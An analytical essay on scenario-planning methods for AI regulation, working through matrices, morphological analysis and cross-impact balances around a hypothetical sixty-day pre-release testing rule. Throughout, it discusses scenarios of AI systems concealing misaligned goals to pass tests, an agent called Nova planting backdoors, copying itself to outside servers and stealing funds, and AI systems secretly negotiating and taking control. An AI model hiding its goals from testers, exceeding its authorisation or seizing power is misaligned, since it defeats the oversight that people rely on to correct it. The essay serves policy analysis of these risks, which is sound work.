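In *Advanced AI*, published the same month, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) place five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, on a chart of how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. They say that these dimensions are "not precisely defined" and that the positions are approximate. The chart is a reader's guide to scenarios that came from a longer process. The Centre says it began with 25 factors, cut them to nine yes-or-no questions and filtered the combinations of answers.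 One question was whether anyone knows a method that reliably makes AI systems share their developer's goals, even when the systems are too capable for people to judge their work. That question helped to generate the scenarios but does not appear on the chart.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains the full scenario narratives, each with two endings. In Plateau, progress stalls and AI settles into narrow uses. In Big AI, a few American companies dominate. In Diplomacy, governments cooperate after a frightening incident, and in Arms Race, the United States and China compete for military advantage. In Take-off, AI systems automate their own development.

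In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova plants hidden ways into its developer's systems while helping the company with cybersecurity. Months later, a user presses another copy of Nova to make fast money from cryptocurrency. That copy rediscovers the hidden entrance, copies itself to rented servers and gathers about $140,000, mainly through phishing and theft from digital wallets, before the company and the American military's Cyber Command shut it down. The user supplied the aim but nobody authorised the means, so Nova is more like a delegate with terrible judgement than a conspirator. Even so, the incident pushes AI safety to the top of diplomatic agendas within weeks, and in the Centre's projections the growth of training compute (the computing power used to train a model) slows significantly.

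In one Take-off ending, by contrast, the Centre projects that the growth of training compute speeds up in 2031 and 2032 because AI systems are trying to consolidate power. In both stories, the speed of progress depends partly on what AI systems do, although making it an axis on the chart makes it look like a driving force.

Take-off also shows that the chart leaves out the AI systems' goals. Its two endings share one history up to early 2030, by which time AI systems run entire organisations and people mostly approve their recommendations. In one, the systems continue to act broadly for human welfare, with some quirks. Many have acquired a drive to solve mathematical problems, which occasionally takes resources that people need. In the other, most of the systems had only appeared aligned, and they take control in 2032. Progress is fast in both endings and the same companies built the systems,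 so a planner who knew only the position on the chart could not tell which ending was coming.

### Giving goals an axis

The regulator could use one axis of its matrix for the missing question, whether AI systems share their developers' goals, and the other for whether there is one leading developer or many.

| | One developer | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| Goals shared | The systems do what one company's managers want. Outside testing is mostly a check on the managers. | Rival companies sell obedient systems. Testing catches careless work. |
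| Goals not shared | Most AI work depends on one family of systems with aims of its own. Outside testers are among the few people who might notice. | Systems with various aims work for rival companies. Testers can compare them, and one may expose another. |

With the matrix, people who would otherwise assume that AI systems do or don't share their developers' goals have to consider both possibilities. The top row, where systems share those goals, is also less safe than it first appears, because such a system is only as safe as its developer. In RAND's Authoritarian Advantage, AI systems help governments watch their citizens and repress dissidents, and nothing in the story suggests that the systems are disobeying.

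The trouble starts when the regulator tries to use the matrix to make its decision.

### Two rows that look alike

Suppose the regulator thinks the two rows equally likely and looks to a safety test for evidence. With invented figures, a model that shares its developer's goals passes 95% of the time. A model that has other goals and makes no effort to hide them passes 30% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the goals are shared is

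(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 76%

A model that conceals its goals can pass as often as an honest one. If every model with other goals concealed them, the probability after a pass would stay at 50%, and the regulator would have learned nothing from sixty days of testing about which row it was in. If half of them did, the probability would rise to about 60%. The regulator does not know which case applies, because that depends on the same hidden fact.

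A failed test is more informative than a passed one. Even if half of the models with unshared goals conceal them, a failure raises the probability that a model has such goals to about 88%. Testing is still worthwhile because it catches some of these models, but a long run of passes is much weaker evidence than it would be for a product that cannot react to the test.

Planners don't know in advance which cell will come about, but they normally expect to see signs over the years and adjust their plans. This works for something like the price of oil. If an AI system conceals its goals, however, reassuring signs build up in both rows. In the Centre's Take-off narrative, a few researchers at the leading company grow uneasy because its systems seem too perfect. Their lie detectors don't help, because they use older models as the standard of honest behaviour, and those models may have learned the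 same tricks.

This problem is serious if the regulator treats the matrix, in Ramírez and Wilkinson's terms, as a grid, because the regulator then wants to locate the world on it and cannot. A regulator who treats the scenarios as frames can still ask how the rule would work on systems that hide their goals, without first establishing whether AI systems do this.

### A plan that moves the world

Planners compare the rule with having no rule by asking which does better in each cell. This example uses only the row in which goals are not shared and scores the harm in each case from 0 to 100, again with invented figures.

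| | No rule | Sixty-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Many developers | 40 | 30 |
| One developer | 70 | 60 |

Harm is higher with one developer because everyone then relies on copies of the same system, and no rival's system can expose its faults. The rule lowers harm by 10 points whether there are many developers or one, so the staff might recommend it without worrying about which will happen.

But a sixty-day delay hurts a small company more than a large one. If the rule drives the small companies out, harm rises from 40, with many developers and no rule, to 60, with one developer and a rule, even though the rule looked better in every cell. An option that is better in each case is better overall only if choosing it does not affect which case occurs. The oil company with the new field overlooked this when it treated the cartel's response as a price.

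The row can shift as well as the column. In Diplomacy, the United States and China agree to stop companies from publicly releasing more capable models. In the Unstable Pause ending, this cuts outside researchers off from the systems they are trying to align, and alignment progress falls behind. In the other ending, Licensed Utopia, research succeeds after the same initial ban. The sixty-day rule could have a similar side effect. If release depends on passing, developers have a strong incentive to train their models until they pass, but that training may not change the models' goals.

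Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed scenario methods for AI risk, points out that one actor may be able to change a parameter that another has to accept as fixed. For example, the number of AI developers is a policy choice for the United States but a given for a small country. A planner can at least note beside each axis which actors can change it, including the planner and the AI systems, and work through the consequences before comparing options cell by cell. The scenarios then have to include how the world moves from one cell to another, so the exercise is no longer quite a matrix.

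### What "no" contains

A system that does not share its developer's goals could want almost anything else. Four invented goal profiles all fall in the same row of the regulator's matrix, but they require quite different policies.

| What the system wants | What it does during the sixty days | What would help the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| A high mark on the current task | Behaves well whenever it expects grading | Tests that look like ordinary use |
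| Successors with its own dispositions | Passes, and steers the training of the next model | People or an unrelated system checking that training |
| More computing power | Passes, because release will bring more machines | Limits on the machines it can reach |
| The welfare of users, ahead of company profits | May tell the testers what the company would prefer to hide | A safe way for it to report problems |

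The last system is misaligned in the sense that it pursues goals its developer did not intend, yet the regulator might welcome it. It could also be dangerous if it were mistaken about users' welfare and nobody could correct it.

Any axis groups different cases together. For example, "high oil price" covers both $90 and $150 a barrel. Because prices lie on a single scale, a new oil field that is profitable at $90 will generally be profitable at $150. AI systems' goals have no such order, so limiting access to computing hardware may contain a system that seeks computing power but make no difference to one that seeks good marks.

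Differences among the systems' goals can even determine a scenario's outcome. In Loss of Control, the darker ending of Take-off, most AI systems are misaligned, but "not misaligned in the same way". Many of their goals clash, so they negotiate in secret for months, each afraid of a war that would destroy them all. They finally agree to build a single successor that will pursue a weighted compromise. A few of them have kept considerable empathy for people, so the successor leaves humanity a set of enclaves with a combined area the size of North America. With a different mix of goals, there might have been no enclaves, or no agreement at all. The months of bargaining might also have given governments a chance to intervene, since systems that fear one another could have reasons to inform on one another. A planner who had classified the episode only as "goals not shared" would have no reason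 to consider that possibility.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Matrices are quick to make, which is very useful when the subject changes quickly. A regulator could redraw one every few months. Futuribles lists speed and flexibility among the technique's hallmarks, along with the diversity of the groups that use it. The Centre's longer process ran from August 2024 to April 2025 and drew on 20 outside experts. The Centre says that even one or two months of AI development can change projected paths substantially, and that it could include some late events only during final review, without structured outside feedback.

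Four named cells are also easy to remember and argue about. A minister who would not read through nine yes-or-no parameters can ask what happens to the power grid in the cell called The AGI Coup. People from different departments can debate a cell without first agreeing on a model of the world. These advantages matter most early on, when a group is trying to find out what it has overlooked, and they hold even if the cells don't cover every possibility.

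Some of the faults also come from the choice of axis, which the regulator can change. It can replace the question about goals with one it can check when it makes its decision, such as whether outside testers are allowed to examine a model's internal activity as well as its answers. For the other axis it can ask, as the Centre does, whether one developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors. Estimates of a lead are rough, but released products are harder to hide than a system's aims might be. The regulator then knows roughly which cell it is in.

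The staff move the question of goals inside the cells by writing two stories for each cell, one in which the systems share their developers' goals and one in which they conceal different goals, much as the Centre gave Take-off two endings. The rule has to be tolerable in both stories. This deals with the indistinguishable rows fairly well, but it requires eight stories instead of four, and a hurried reader who looks only at the axes may see no AI actor at all. It does not stop the rule from changing the number of developers. It also leaves open which concealed goals to write about, and one story about concealment per cell is too few for the four profiles above.

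### How quickly combinations multiply

If each profile had its own row, the matrix would have five rows, including one for shared goals. Two columns, for one developer or many, would make 10 cells. Adding three speeds of progress would make 30, and adding whether outside testers have access would make 60.

Convergence Analysis illustrates the same growth with a three-by-three grid drawn from published work on AI. One axis uses the economist Anton Korinek's three timelines: "business as usual", AGI in about 20 years and AGI in about five. The other uses three levels of difficulty for making AI safe, which the AI company Anthropic calls optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic. A person can still go through nine cells one at a time, but Convergence Analysis says this kind of reasoning is usually limited to about four to six parameters, depending on how many values each can take.

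Hua and Belfield used five parameters to examine whether the European Union could still enforce its competition law as AI develops. They allowed three values each for the main input to AI progress, the speed of development, the capability of the systems and the number of leading developers. The fifth parameter, with six values, covered whether those developers are companies or states and whether they compete or cooperate. Together, the parameters give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 combinations. None of them concerns what the AI systems want, and adding a yes-or-no question about that would double the total to 972.

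Hua and Belfield assessed the law against each parameter separately, which kept the work manageable but lost most of the benefit of combining parameters. Convergence Analysis illustrates this with its own grid. A planner considering each parameter separately might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, and easy alignment to hard. But if alignment is easy, the same planner might want AGI sooner, because its benefits would probably outweigh its risks. The value of the sixty-day rule likewise depends on the combination of how many developers there are, what goals their systems have, and whether the systems hide them. Kilian and colleagues, whose work the review also covers, kept 14 parameters together and got more than 15 million combinations, which they used a computer to sort.

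## Does combining many variables and removing contradictions do better?

Nobody can read 15 million scenarios, but a planner can discard many of them unread if the same few contradictions appear in them. In morphological analysis, planners find those contradictions by checking the variables' possible values in pairs. If two values cannot occur together, planners remove every scenario that contains both.

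Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss-American astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, developed the method in the 1940s. Ritchey (2009), in *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis*, writes that Zwicky used it to classify astronomical objects, develop jet and rocket engines and think through the law of space travel. In the early 1990s, Ritchey and others at the Swedish Defence Research Agency built what they thought was a new method, then learned that Zwicky had already developed it. They added software in 1995, which let planners work with tables too large to check by hand.

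### Counting combinations and counting pairs

Suppose the regulator considering the sixty-day testing rule starts with three yes-or-no uncertainties: whether more than one company leads the field, whether leading companies share safety findings with each other, and whether outsiders test models before release. These give eight combinations.

| Leading companies | Share findings with each other | Outside testing | Result |
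|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Yes | Removed |
| One | Yes | No | Removed |
| One | No | Yes | Kept |
| One | No | No | Kept |
| Several | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Several | Yes | No | Kept |
| Several | No | Yes | Kept |
| Several | No | No | Kept |

A company that leads alone has no other leader to share with, so this single contradiction removes two combinations and leaves six.

If the variables have v₁, v₂, … vₙ values, the two counts are

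combinations = v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ

pairwise judgements = v₁v₂ + v₁v₃ + … + vₙ₋₁vₙ

The small table has eight combinations but twelve pairs of values, so the staff would do better to read the combinations. Larger tables reverse this. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives an example with four variables of four values each and one of three, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 768 combinations. Six pairs of variables need 16 judgements each and the other four need 12 each, for a total of 144. Nine variables of four values each make 262,144 combinations but 576 pairs of values.

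### What planners count as a contradiction

This judging of pairs is called cross-consistency assessment. Ritchey distinguishes logical, empirical and normative grounds for rejecting a pair. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, building only in the largest cities logically contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter. In a Japanese study of disasters, the pair "earthquake" and "prevent the hazard" failed on empirical grounds, because nobody can yet prevent an earthquake. Swedish fire chiefs rejected specialised equipment without specialised training on normative grounds, because it was bad policy, although they knew it was possible.

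Normative rejections are risky when the subject is AI. Letting AI systems run a company's research with almost no supervision is bad practice, but if planners exclude it for that reason, they leave out one of the futures that most needs a plan. Ritchey wants planners to record the reason for each judgement as they make it, so that others can see which pairs the planners thought impossible and which they merely disliked.

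Empirical rejections can also strongly affect which scenarios remain. Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* describes a table for Norwegian defence planning with four variables (the actor, its goal, its method and its means). The group judged 176 pairs of values and cut 768 combinations to 12, which they sorted into six classes of threat, from strategic attack to peacetime military operations. They ruled out a state taking military control of all of Norway because they thought Russia was the only candidate and lacked the capacity. They also assumed that overthrowing the government would require such control, which eliminated every scenario with that goal as well. Johansen recommends changing the doubtful judgements to see how the surviving set changes.

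Ritchey (2022) writes in *General Morphological Analysis* that checking pairs for contradictions typically removes 90% or even 99% of the combinations. But in an earlier guide, Ritchey warns that tables about the distant future often keep far more, because planners can confidently exclude very little. This is likely true of AI over ten or thirty years.

### Fifteen million combinations

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey applied a version of the method to AI in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2022; published in the journal *Futures* in 2023). They chose 14 variables, which they call dimensions, covering the technology, the competition to build it and the means of controlling it. Four dimensions have four values and ten have three, giving 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations.

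They then surveyed people in AI companies, universities, government and groups concerned with AI risk, and received 42 responses on impact and 79 on likelihood. *AI Alternative Futures*, the public call for participants, asked for ratings of individual elements rather than whole scenarios, and its author later told a reader that the survey was "rather ambiguous". On a scale from 0 to 1, respondents gave the highest impact rating (0.88) to a fast takeoff, in which a system goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days at most.

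The survey's timelines are out of date, since respondents answered in 2022, when Google's PaLM and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 were the surprising new systems. They thought high-level AI most likely to arrive in 20 to 40 years, which Kilian and colleagues translate as roughly 2042 to 2062. One value of the capability dimension, "low", assumes that AI stays about as capable as it was in 2022. AI's progress since then has ruled that out, and deleting the value would remove a quarter of the combinations, or nearly 3.8 million. For newer ratings, a planner could use MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which experts estimated the probability of each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, instead of giving a single impact score.

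Kilian and colleagues turned the ratings into scenarios by averaging them in pairs. For example, human-level AI scored 0.74 for impact and 0.51 for likelihood. A competitive takeoff, in which governments and companies race for an advantage they anticipate, scored 0.50 and 0.55. Averaging these gives the pair 0.62 for impact and 0.53 for likelihood. Kilian's team did this for 1,120 pairs and grouped the results with k-means clustering. This method places a chosen number of centres among the data points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The researchers used four groups and wrote a scenario from each.

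| Future | What happens | When advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Countries turn inward, AI remains weak, and people misusing it are the main danger. | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Large companies gain power as AI develops faster than institutions can adjust. | 2042 to 2062 |
| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Many AI agents interact across networks and become hard to control. | 2042 to 2062 |
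| Emergence | An arms race leads to a sudden jump in ability in a non-Western state, with systems that seek power. | Before 2042 |

The computer sorted pairs of values, not the 15 million combinations, and each pair covers only two of a scenario's 14 dimensions. The researchers then assembled the full scenarios by assigning each value to the group in which it scored highest.

### Similar scores do not make a scenario

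Two values can have similar scores, or an ordinary average score, and still be unable to occur together. Low capability and a fast takeoff contradict each other by definition, since AI that barely improves cannot become superintelligent within days. But their average score is almost the same as that of weak international governance and the first advanced AI coming from Africa or Latin America, which are compatible.

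| Pair | Average impact | Average likelihood | Can both happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low capability and fast takeoff | 0.645 | 0.36 | No |
| Weak governance and first developed in Africa or Latin America | 0.63 | 0.355 | Yes |

A program that clusters pairs by these scores would very probably put them in the same group.

The averaged likelihoods are also hard to interpret. Low capability scored 0.27 and a fast takeoff 0.45, which gives an average of 0.36. If the scores were probabilities, the chance of both happening could be at most 0.27. The scores cannot be ordinary probabilities, though, because the likelihoods of the three mutually exclusive timelines add up to 1.51.

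Kilian and colleagues describe a cross-consistency assessment, but judging by the published numbers, it seems to have removed few contradictions, if any. The text gives 47 values, but the results table and the appendix's definitions for the 14 dimensions each list 46, which also matches the figure of 15,116,544 possible combinations. Those 46 values allow only 981 pairs from different dimensions, fewer than the 1,120 that remained after filtering. The appendix also defines three routes to superintelligence outside the 14 dimensions. Counting them as a fifteenth dimension gives 1,119 pairs, so they may account for nearly all of the difference, in which case the filter removed no contradictory pairs. Kilian and colleagues' example of an inconsistent pair is a value matched with itself.

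They also calculated correlations between the ratings, which come closer to showing how values relate. For instance, ratings for a fast takeoff had a strong negative correlation with ratings for high-level AI taking more than 40 years. But nothing prevents a fast takeoff in 2070. The correlation may reflect how respondents thought, but it doesn't show which futures are possible.

The four futures can still be useful, because they differ considerably and someone can test a strategy against Emergence regardless of how Kilian and colleagues arrived at it. Rating 46 values is also much less work than judging 981 pairs, which would take more than 16 hours at a minute each. With Ritchey's procedure, analysts would shorten that by first identifying which of the 91 pairs of dimensions constrain each other directly and skipping the rest. But the survey cannot provide the main benefit of morphological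 analysis, which is a reason to believe that the parts of each scenario fit together.

### Where the AI system's aims went

In this table, an AI system's own aims appear under "technical safety risks". One of that dimension's three values is influence-seeking, in which systems acquire resources and may deceive people to avoid being changed. Respondents took this possibility seriously, rating its impact at 0.84 and its likelihood at 0.65. A separate dimension called "actor" lists a coalition of states, a nation, an institution and an individual, because it covers who builds the first advanced AI.

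A planner can therefore combine influence-seeking with an arms race or with a lone developer. The table lists influence-seeking as a type of danger, and all the parties in it are human. It has no place to record what the AI system wants influence for, what it already controls, or whether anyone can tell.

A strict check of the definitions would also have shown that the variable for technical safety risks lacks a value for AI systems that do what their developers intend. According to the appendix, "alignment is under control" when misuse is the dominant risk. But all three values under technical safety risks describe some failure of alignment, so misuse contradicts every one of them. Removing those pairs would eliminate all of the roughly five million combinations in which misuse dominates. When a value has no compatible partner in another variable, Ritchey's remedy is to add an option such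 as "none of the above", which here would cover the missing case.

### A table with the AI system in it

Johansen's four variables are a better starting point because they describe a party and what it is trying to do. The Norwegian table lists states, networks, businesses and individuals as actors. Adding AI systems as a fifth kind would create 192 more combinations but only 18 more pairs to judge. Zwicky might have approved, since *The morphological approach*, his own account, recommends taking a statement that others believe, denying that it is absolutely true and generalising it. The statement "actors are people" is a good candidate for this.

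The Norwegian list of goals, which includes regime change and economic gain, fits AI systems less well. The regulator can instead use the four goal profiles that its two-by-two matrix had to group together, and add one for systems that share their developer's goals. It also needs variables for what the systems control and how visible their goals are.

| What the systems want | What they control | Where their goals show | What testers may examine | What the tests identify |
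|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer wants | Tools for the current task | In their answers | Nothing | Their real goals |
| High marks on the current task | The company's research computers | Only in their internal activity | Answers | Not their real goals |
| Successors with their own dispositions | Machines outside the company | Nowhere that testers know how to look | Answers and internal activity | |
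| More computing power | | | | |
| Users' welfare, ahead of profits | | | | |

Each column again lists the possible values of one variable, and a scenario takes one value from each column. This gives 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270 possible scenarios and 100 pairs of values from different columns.

A system that shares its developer's goals may still hide them, because the company may want to conceal what its systems are for and the system would help. The staff would therefore be mistaken to reject this combination, even though honest systems seem to have nothing to hide. Nor can the staff reject any pairing of goals with resources, because a system may want far more than it can get, just as a poor state may want an empire.

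Two pairs are real contradictions. Tests cannot identify goals that are not visible anywhere testers know how to look, and they cannot identify any goals if testers are not allowed to examine anything. Removing the combinations that contain either pair leaves 195, or 72% of the table. This reduction is much smaller than those Ritchey reports because goals rule out very little by themselves. Adding them to a table therefore multiplies the scenarios but gives planners few new reasons to remove any.

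The table is still useful because planners can fix some values and examine what remains. Suppose the staff fix the case in which systems control the company's research computers and want successors that share their dispositions. If the systems' goals show only in internal activity, the sixty-day rule can reveal them only if testers may examine that activity as well as answers. If the goals show nowhere, no version of the rule will reveal them, and the regulator has to consider limits on what the systems control. The matrix put both cases in one row, "goals not shared". The number of surviving combinations does not indicate how likely each case is, and the staff would still have to decide which are worth a written scenario.

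### Contradictions that take three

Pairwise checks miss one contradiction, in which the systems' goals show only in their internal activity, testers may examine only answers, and the tests identify the real goals. Any two of these conditions can be true without the third. Testers who examine only answers can miss goals that show only in internal activity, but they can identify goals that show in answers. Tests can also identify goals that show only in internal activity if testers may examine it. Removing the combinations that contain all three conditions eliminates another 15 and leaves 180.

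Kempf (2015), in *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling*, uses a holiday-planning table to show that three values can be compatible in pairs but not all together. A trip of one to two weeks can cost €250 to €500, a stay in an all-inclusive hotel can cost the same, and such a stay can last one to two weeks, but Kempf judges that nobody will get all three. Pairwise checks reduced the table from 16,200 combinations to 4,641. Kempf then chose groups of three variables that seemed likely to conflict and judged 678 triples of values, reducing the total to 1,786.

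More than half of the holidays that had passed the pairwise check were therefore impossible or nearly so. Kempf admits that the example suits the technique, because cost depends on almost everything else. Success in a safety test similarly depends on what the system does, what it hides and what testers can reach. Planners working on AI should expect many such triples, but a large table contains too many combinations of three to check them all. The 14 dimensions that Kilian and colleagues used would produce 12,856.

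People can also read each surviving combination as a whole, as in Field Anomaly Relaxation, a version of the method by the American futures researcher Russell Rhyne. *Futures Map* describes this check as relying on expert judgement and group discussion, with no mathematical model. The check can catch a contradiction among any number of values, if the pairwise stage has left few enough combinations to read. A group could read the regulator's 180 in a day or two.

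### The missing order of events

Even a combination with no contradictions can describe more than one history. Suppose the systems want more computing power, control machines outside the company, and have had their goals identified by testers. The testers may have found out first, with the systems gaining the outside machines while managers argued about what to do, or the systems may have had the machines before testing began. Both histories have the same five values, but a rule that lets testers cut off a model's access at once could work in the first and would come too late in the second. Johansen describes scenarios of this kind as static points, not as processes with causes and effects.

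Rhyne's method deals with this by arranging the surviving combinations in a tree. Duczynski, in *A Practitioner's Experience of Using Field Anomaly Relaxation (FAR) to Craft Futures*, describes using it with Australian special forces. The team chose seven drivers, including political will, regional stability and technology, and cut 14,400 combinations to 403 by checking pairs for contradictions. They merged similar combinations into 46 clusters, wrote each on a sticky note and moved the notes around a wall until they agreed on which situation could lead to which. One branch led from a fairly stable region to environmental catastrophe and a weaker economy, and the team suggested forest burning in Malaysia and Indonesia as a possible cause.

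A regulator could do the same with its 180 combinations, and the tree would separate the two histories of the outside machines. But the regulator would have to drop one of Duczynski's rules. The Australian group accepted only drivers that their organisation could not influence, and that rule would exclude what testers may examine and anything an AI system does in response.

Participants also have to work out the causal links themselves. In a cross-consistency assessment, two values that can coexist get the same mark whether one encourages the other or works against it. "Many developers" and "a sixty-day testing rule" would be marked compatible, even though the rule could drive small companies out, as in the matrix example.

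## Can scenarios be checked for how their parts push on one another?

In a cross-impact balance, experts score how strongly each part of a scenario promotes or hinders the others. They can record, for example, that a testing rule may drive out small companies.

Gordon and Hayward introduced cross-impact analysis in 1968. Critics of the early versions objected that analysts were putting rough judgements through elaborate calculations. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed the balance version in 2001 and described it in full in 2006. His *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009) sets out the mathematics. An analyst can do a small balance analysis on paper, because it needs only addition and comparison.

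### Adding up the columns

In this method the variables are "descriptors" and their possible values are "states". Experts score each state's direct influence on every state of the other descriptors, usually from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the rows for its chosen states, column by column. This gives a sum for every state, including those the scenario did not choose. The scenario is consistent if each chosen state has the highest sum for its descriptor or ties for it.

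In symbols, let zᵢ be the state chosen for descriptor i, and let Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) be its score on state l of descriptor j. The scenario is consistent if, for every descriptor j and every state l of that descriptor,

Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

Weimer-Jehle illustrates the check with five people who can each agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent. In one scenario, Tom is indifferent, Helen agrees and Max disagrees. Helen's view pushes Tom towards agreeing by 3 and Max's pushes him away from it by 2, so the scenario fails because agreeing scores +1 for Tom and indifference scores only 0. Only two of the 243 combinations pass. In one, everyone is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray share an opinion in both, although neither directly influences the other. A check for pairwise contradictions would have missed this, since nothing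 about the pair alone rules out their disagreeing.

Only the differences between a descriptor's sums affect which scenarios pass. If an expert adds 5 to every score for how Helen's agreeing affects Tom, the same scenarios pass. Analysts usually make each such group of scores add up to zero, so that a push towards one state is also a push away from the others.

### Eleven stable futures out of four million

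Homer-Dixon, Lawrence and colleagues (2025), in *Polycrisis Core Model*, used the method to look for stable global conditions in 2040. The team, at the Cascade Institute in Canada, chose 11 descriptors, including energy, food, conflict and type of government, with 45 states in all and 4.05 million possible combinations. The matrix needed 1,832 scores, twice as many as a check for contradictions would have needed, because each pair of states needs a score in both directions.

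Of the eleven consistent combinations, nine are similar futures of poverty, authoritarian rule and violence, which the team groups as "Illiberal Decline". Another, "Mad Max", is a general collapse, and the last, "Hope", combines strong democracy with guided growth and falling environmental damage.

The team then checked where the inconsistent combinations would settle. The software moves each descriptor to the state with the highest sum, recalculates, and repeats. More than three million combinations ended in Illiberal Decline, about half a million in Mad Max and about ten thousand in Hope.

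Homer-Dixon and colleagues regard the consistent scenarios as the world's most probable futures, but the number of starting combinations that end in each is a poor guide to its probability. Every combination counts equally, although the world starts from only one of them. Weimer-Jehle also points out that the counts can change with the rule for adjusting descriptors, although the list of consistent scenarios does not. Some of the eleven scenarios are nearly the same. Two of those with the highest counts differ only in whether the climate is on course to warm by more than 4°C, so the two levels of warming must have tied, and a change of one point in one score could remove either scenario.

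The Cascade team also uses an unusual scoring system, in which a larger number means greater confidence that an influence exists, rather than a stronger influence as in Weimer-Jehle's work. A slight effect that everyone is sure of can therefore outweigh a large one that is in doubt. A zero can mean that there is no influence, that opposing influences cancel out, or that the team was too uncertain to judge. Much of what planners would like to know about advanced AI is too uncertain to judge, so it would score zero and add nothing to the sums.

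AI could enter this model only through the descriptor for information technology, whose three states are limited, managed and unmanaged rollout. But the method also allows a descriptor for what an AI system does, so that the system's conduct can respond to the rest of the scenario.

### An AI system in the balance

Suppose the regulator reduces its problem to three descriptors with two states each. Oversight is strict or light, competition between AI companies is intense or restrained, and the leading AI systems are compliant or covertly influence-seeking, meaning that they secretly gather access and resources. The scores below are invented. Each pair of scores gives the push on the first and second states named at the top of the column.

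| Source of the push | On oversight (strict, light) | On competition (intense, restrained) | On AI conduct (compliant, covert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict oversight | | −2, +2 | +2, −2 |
| Light oversight | | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| Intense competition | −2, +2 | | −1, +1 |
| Restrained competition | +2, −2 | | +1, −1 |
| Compliant AI | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | |
| Covert AI, unseen | −1, +1 | +1, −1 | |
| Covert AI, seen | +3, −3 | −2, +2 | |

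Compliant systems lead regulators to relax a little and companies to deploy faster. Undetected covert systems get exactly the same scores for their effect on regulators and companies, because neither group can react to a difference it can't see. Once people notice the covert behavior, regulators tighten the rules and companies hold back on deployment.

One scenario combines light oversight, intense competition and unseen covert conduct. In it, strict oversight scores −3 (−2 from competition and −1 from the AI systems), while light oversight scores +3. Intense competition scores +2 (+1 from each of the other two descriptors), and restrained competition scores −2. Covert conduct also scores +2, compared with −2 for its alternative. Each state in the scenario scores higher than its alternative, so the scenario is consistent. The table shows which descriptors fail this test in each of the eight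 scenarios.

| Oversight | Competition | AI conduct | If covert conduct is unseen | If covert conduct is seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Restrained | Compliant | Consistent | Consistent |
| Strict | Restrained | Covert | AI conduct | AI conduct |
| Strict | Intense | Compliant | Oversight, competition | Oversight, competition |
| Strict | Intense | Covert | All three | Competition, AI conduct |
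| Light | Restrained | Compliant | Oversight, competition | Oversight, competition |
| Light | Restrained | Covert | Oversight, competition | Oversight |
| Light | Intense | Compliant | AI conduct | AI conduct |
| Light | Intense | Covert | Consistent | Oversight, competition |

Two very different futures can each sustain themselves when covert conduct is unseen, but only the one with strict oversight, restrained competition and compliant AI remains when it is seen. In this example, discovery changes the outcome through the regulator and the companies, and only if they react strongly enough. It has no direct effect on the AI systems, since the scores in the last column of the first table are the same either way. If discovery pushed oversight towards strict and competition towards restrained by only one point each, the covert future would remain consistent, because intense competition would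 still keep oversight light.

This gives a regulator an argument about where to intervene, which the two-by-two matrix and the table of compatible values did not provide. Giving testers access to a model's internal activity could remove a bad future that would otherwise sustain itself. The example has to set visibility from outside the matrix, though, and the regulator would rather know what changes it. The regulator could split "covert" into two states, seen and unseen, and score how much more likely strict oversight makes discovery. Weimer-Jehle proves that every system with a finite number of states has a cross-impact matrix that represents it, though the matrix may need additional descriptors and states.

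A future removed from the consistent set can still happen. If people discover covert conduct by AI systems under light oversight and intense competition, the descriptors for oversight and competition change first, and the systems become compliant only afterwards. The adjustment might take years, and a system with access to power stations could do permanent damage in that time. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) makes the related objection that people who assess risks usually want an estimate that may be too high but not too low, and cross-impact methods without probabilities are a poor basis for one. Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, offer a version with probabilities, but these are hard to supply for AI systems that hide what they do.

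### Who moves first

Suppose the world is in the covert future, nobody has noticed, and the regulator imposes strict oversight anyway. The new combination (strict, intense, covert) is inconsistent, so at least one descriptor must change. Weimer-Jehle describes several rules for adjusting descriptors, and three of them each lead to a different result here.

| Rule for adjusting | What happens to the new oversight |
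|---|---|
| The descriptor under most strain moves first | Oversight returns to light, and the covert future resumes. |
| All descriptors move at once | Oversight and competition keep reversing, and the scenario never settles. |
| The fastest descriptor moves first, and oversight is the slowest | Companies hold back, AI systems comply, and strict oversight lasts. |

The strain is greatest on oversight because light oversight outscores strict oversight by 6 points, while the gaps for the other two descriptors are 2 points. Politically, this might mean that a regulator gives way to industry within months. But if a law fixed the rule for five years, the companies would have to adjust first, and the new arrangement would support itself by the time the law came up for renewal. The scores are the same in each case, but how long each party can hold out differs, and the planner has to find that out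 some other way.

### When one score decides

The hopeful future depends heavily on the judgement that strict oversight makes AI systems compliant. The example scores this effect at +2 for compliant and −2 for covert, but an expert could reasonably reverse the signs. Strict oversight might only teach AI systems what their overseers reward, as the o3 researchers warned that training could.

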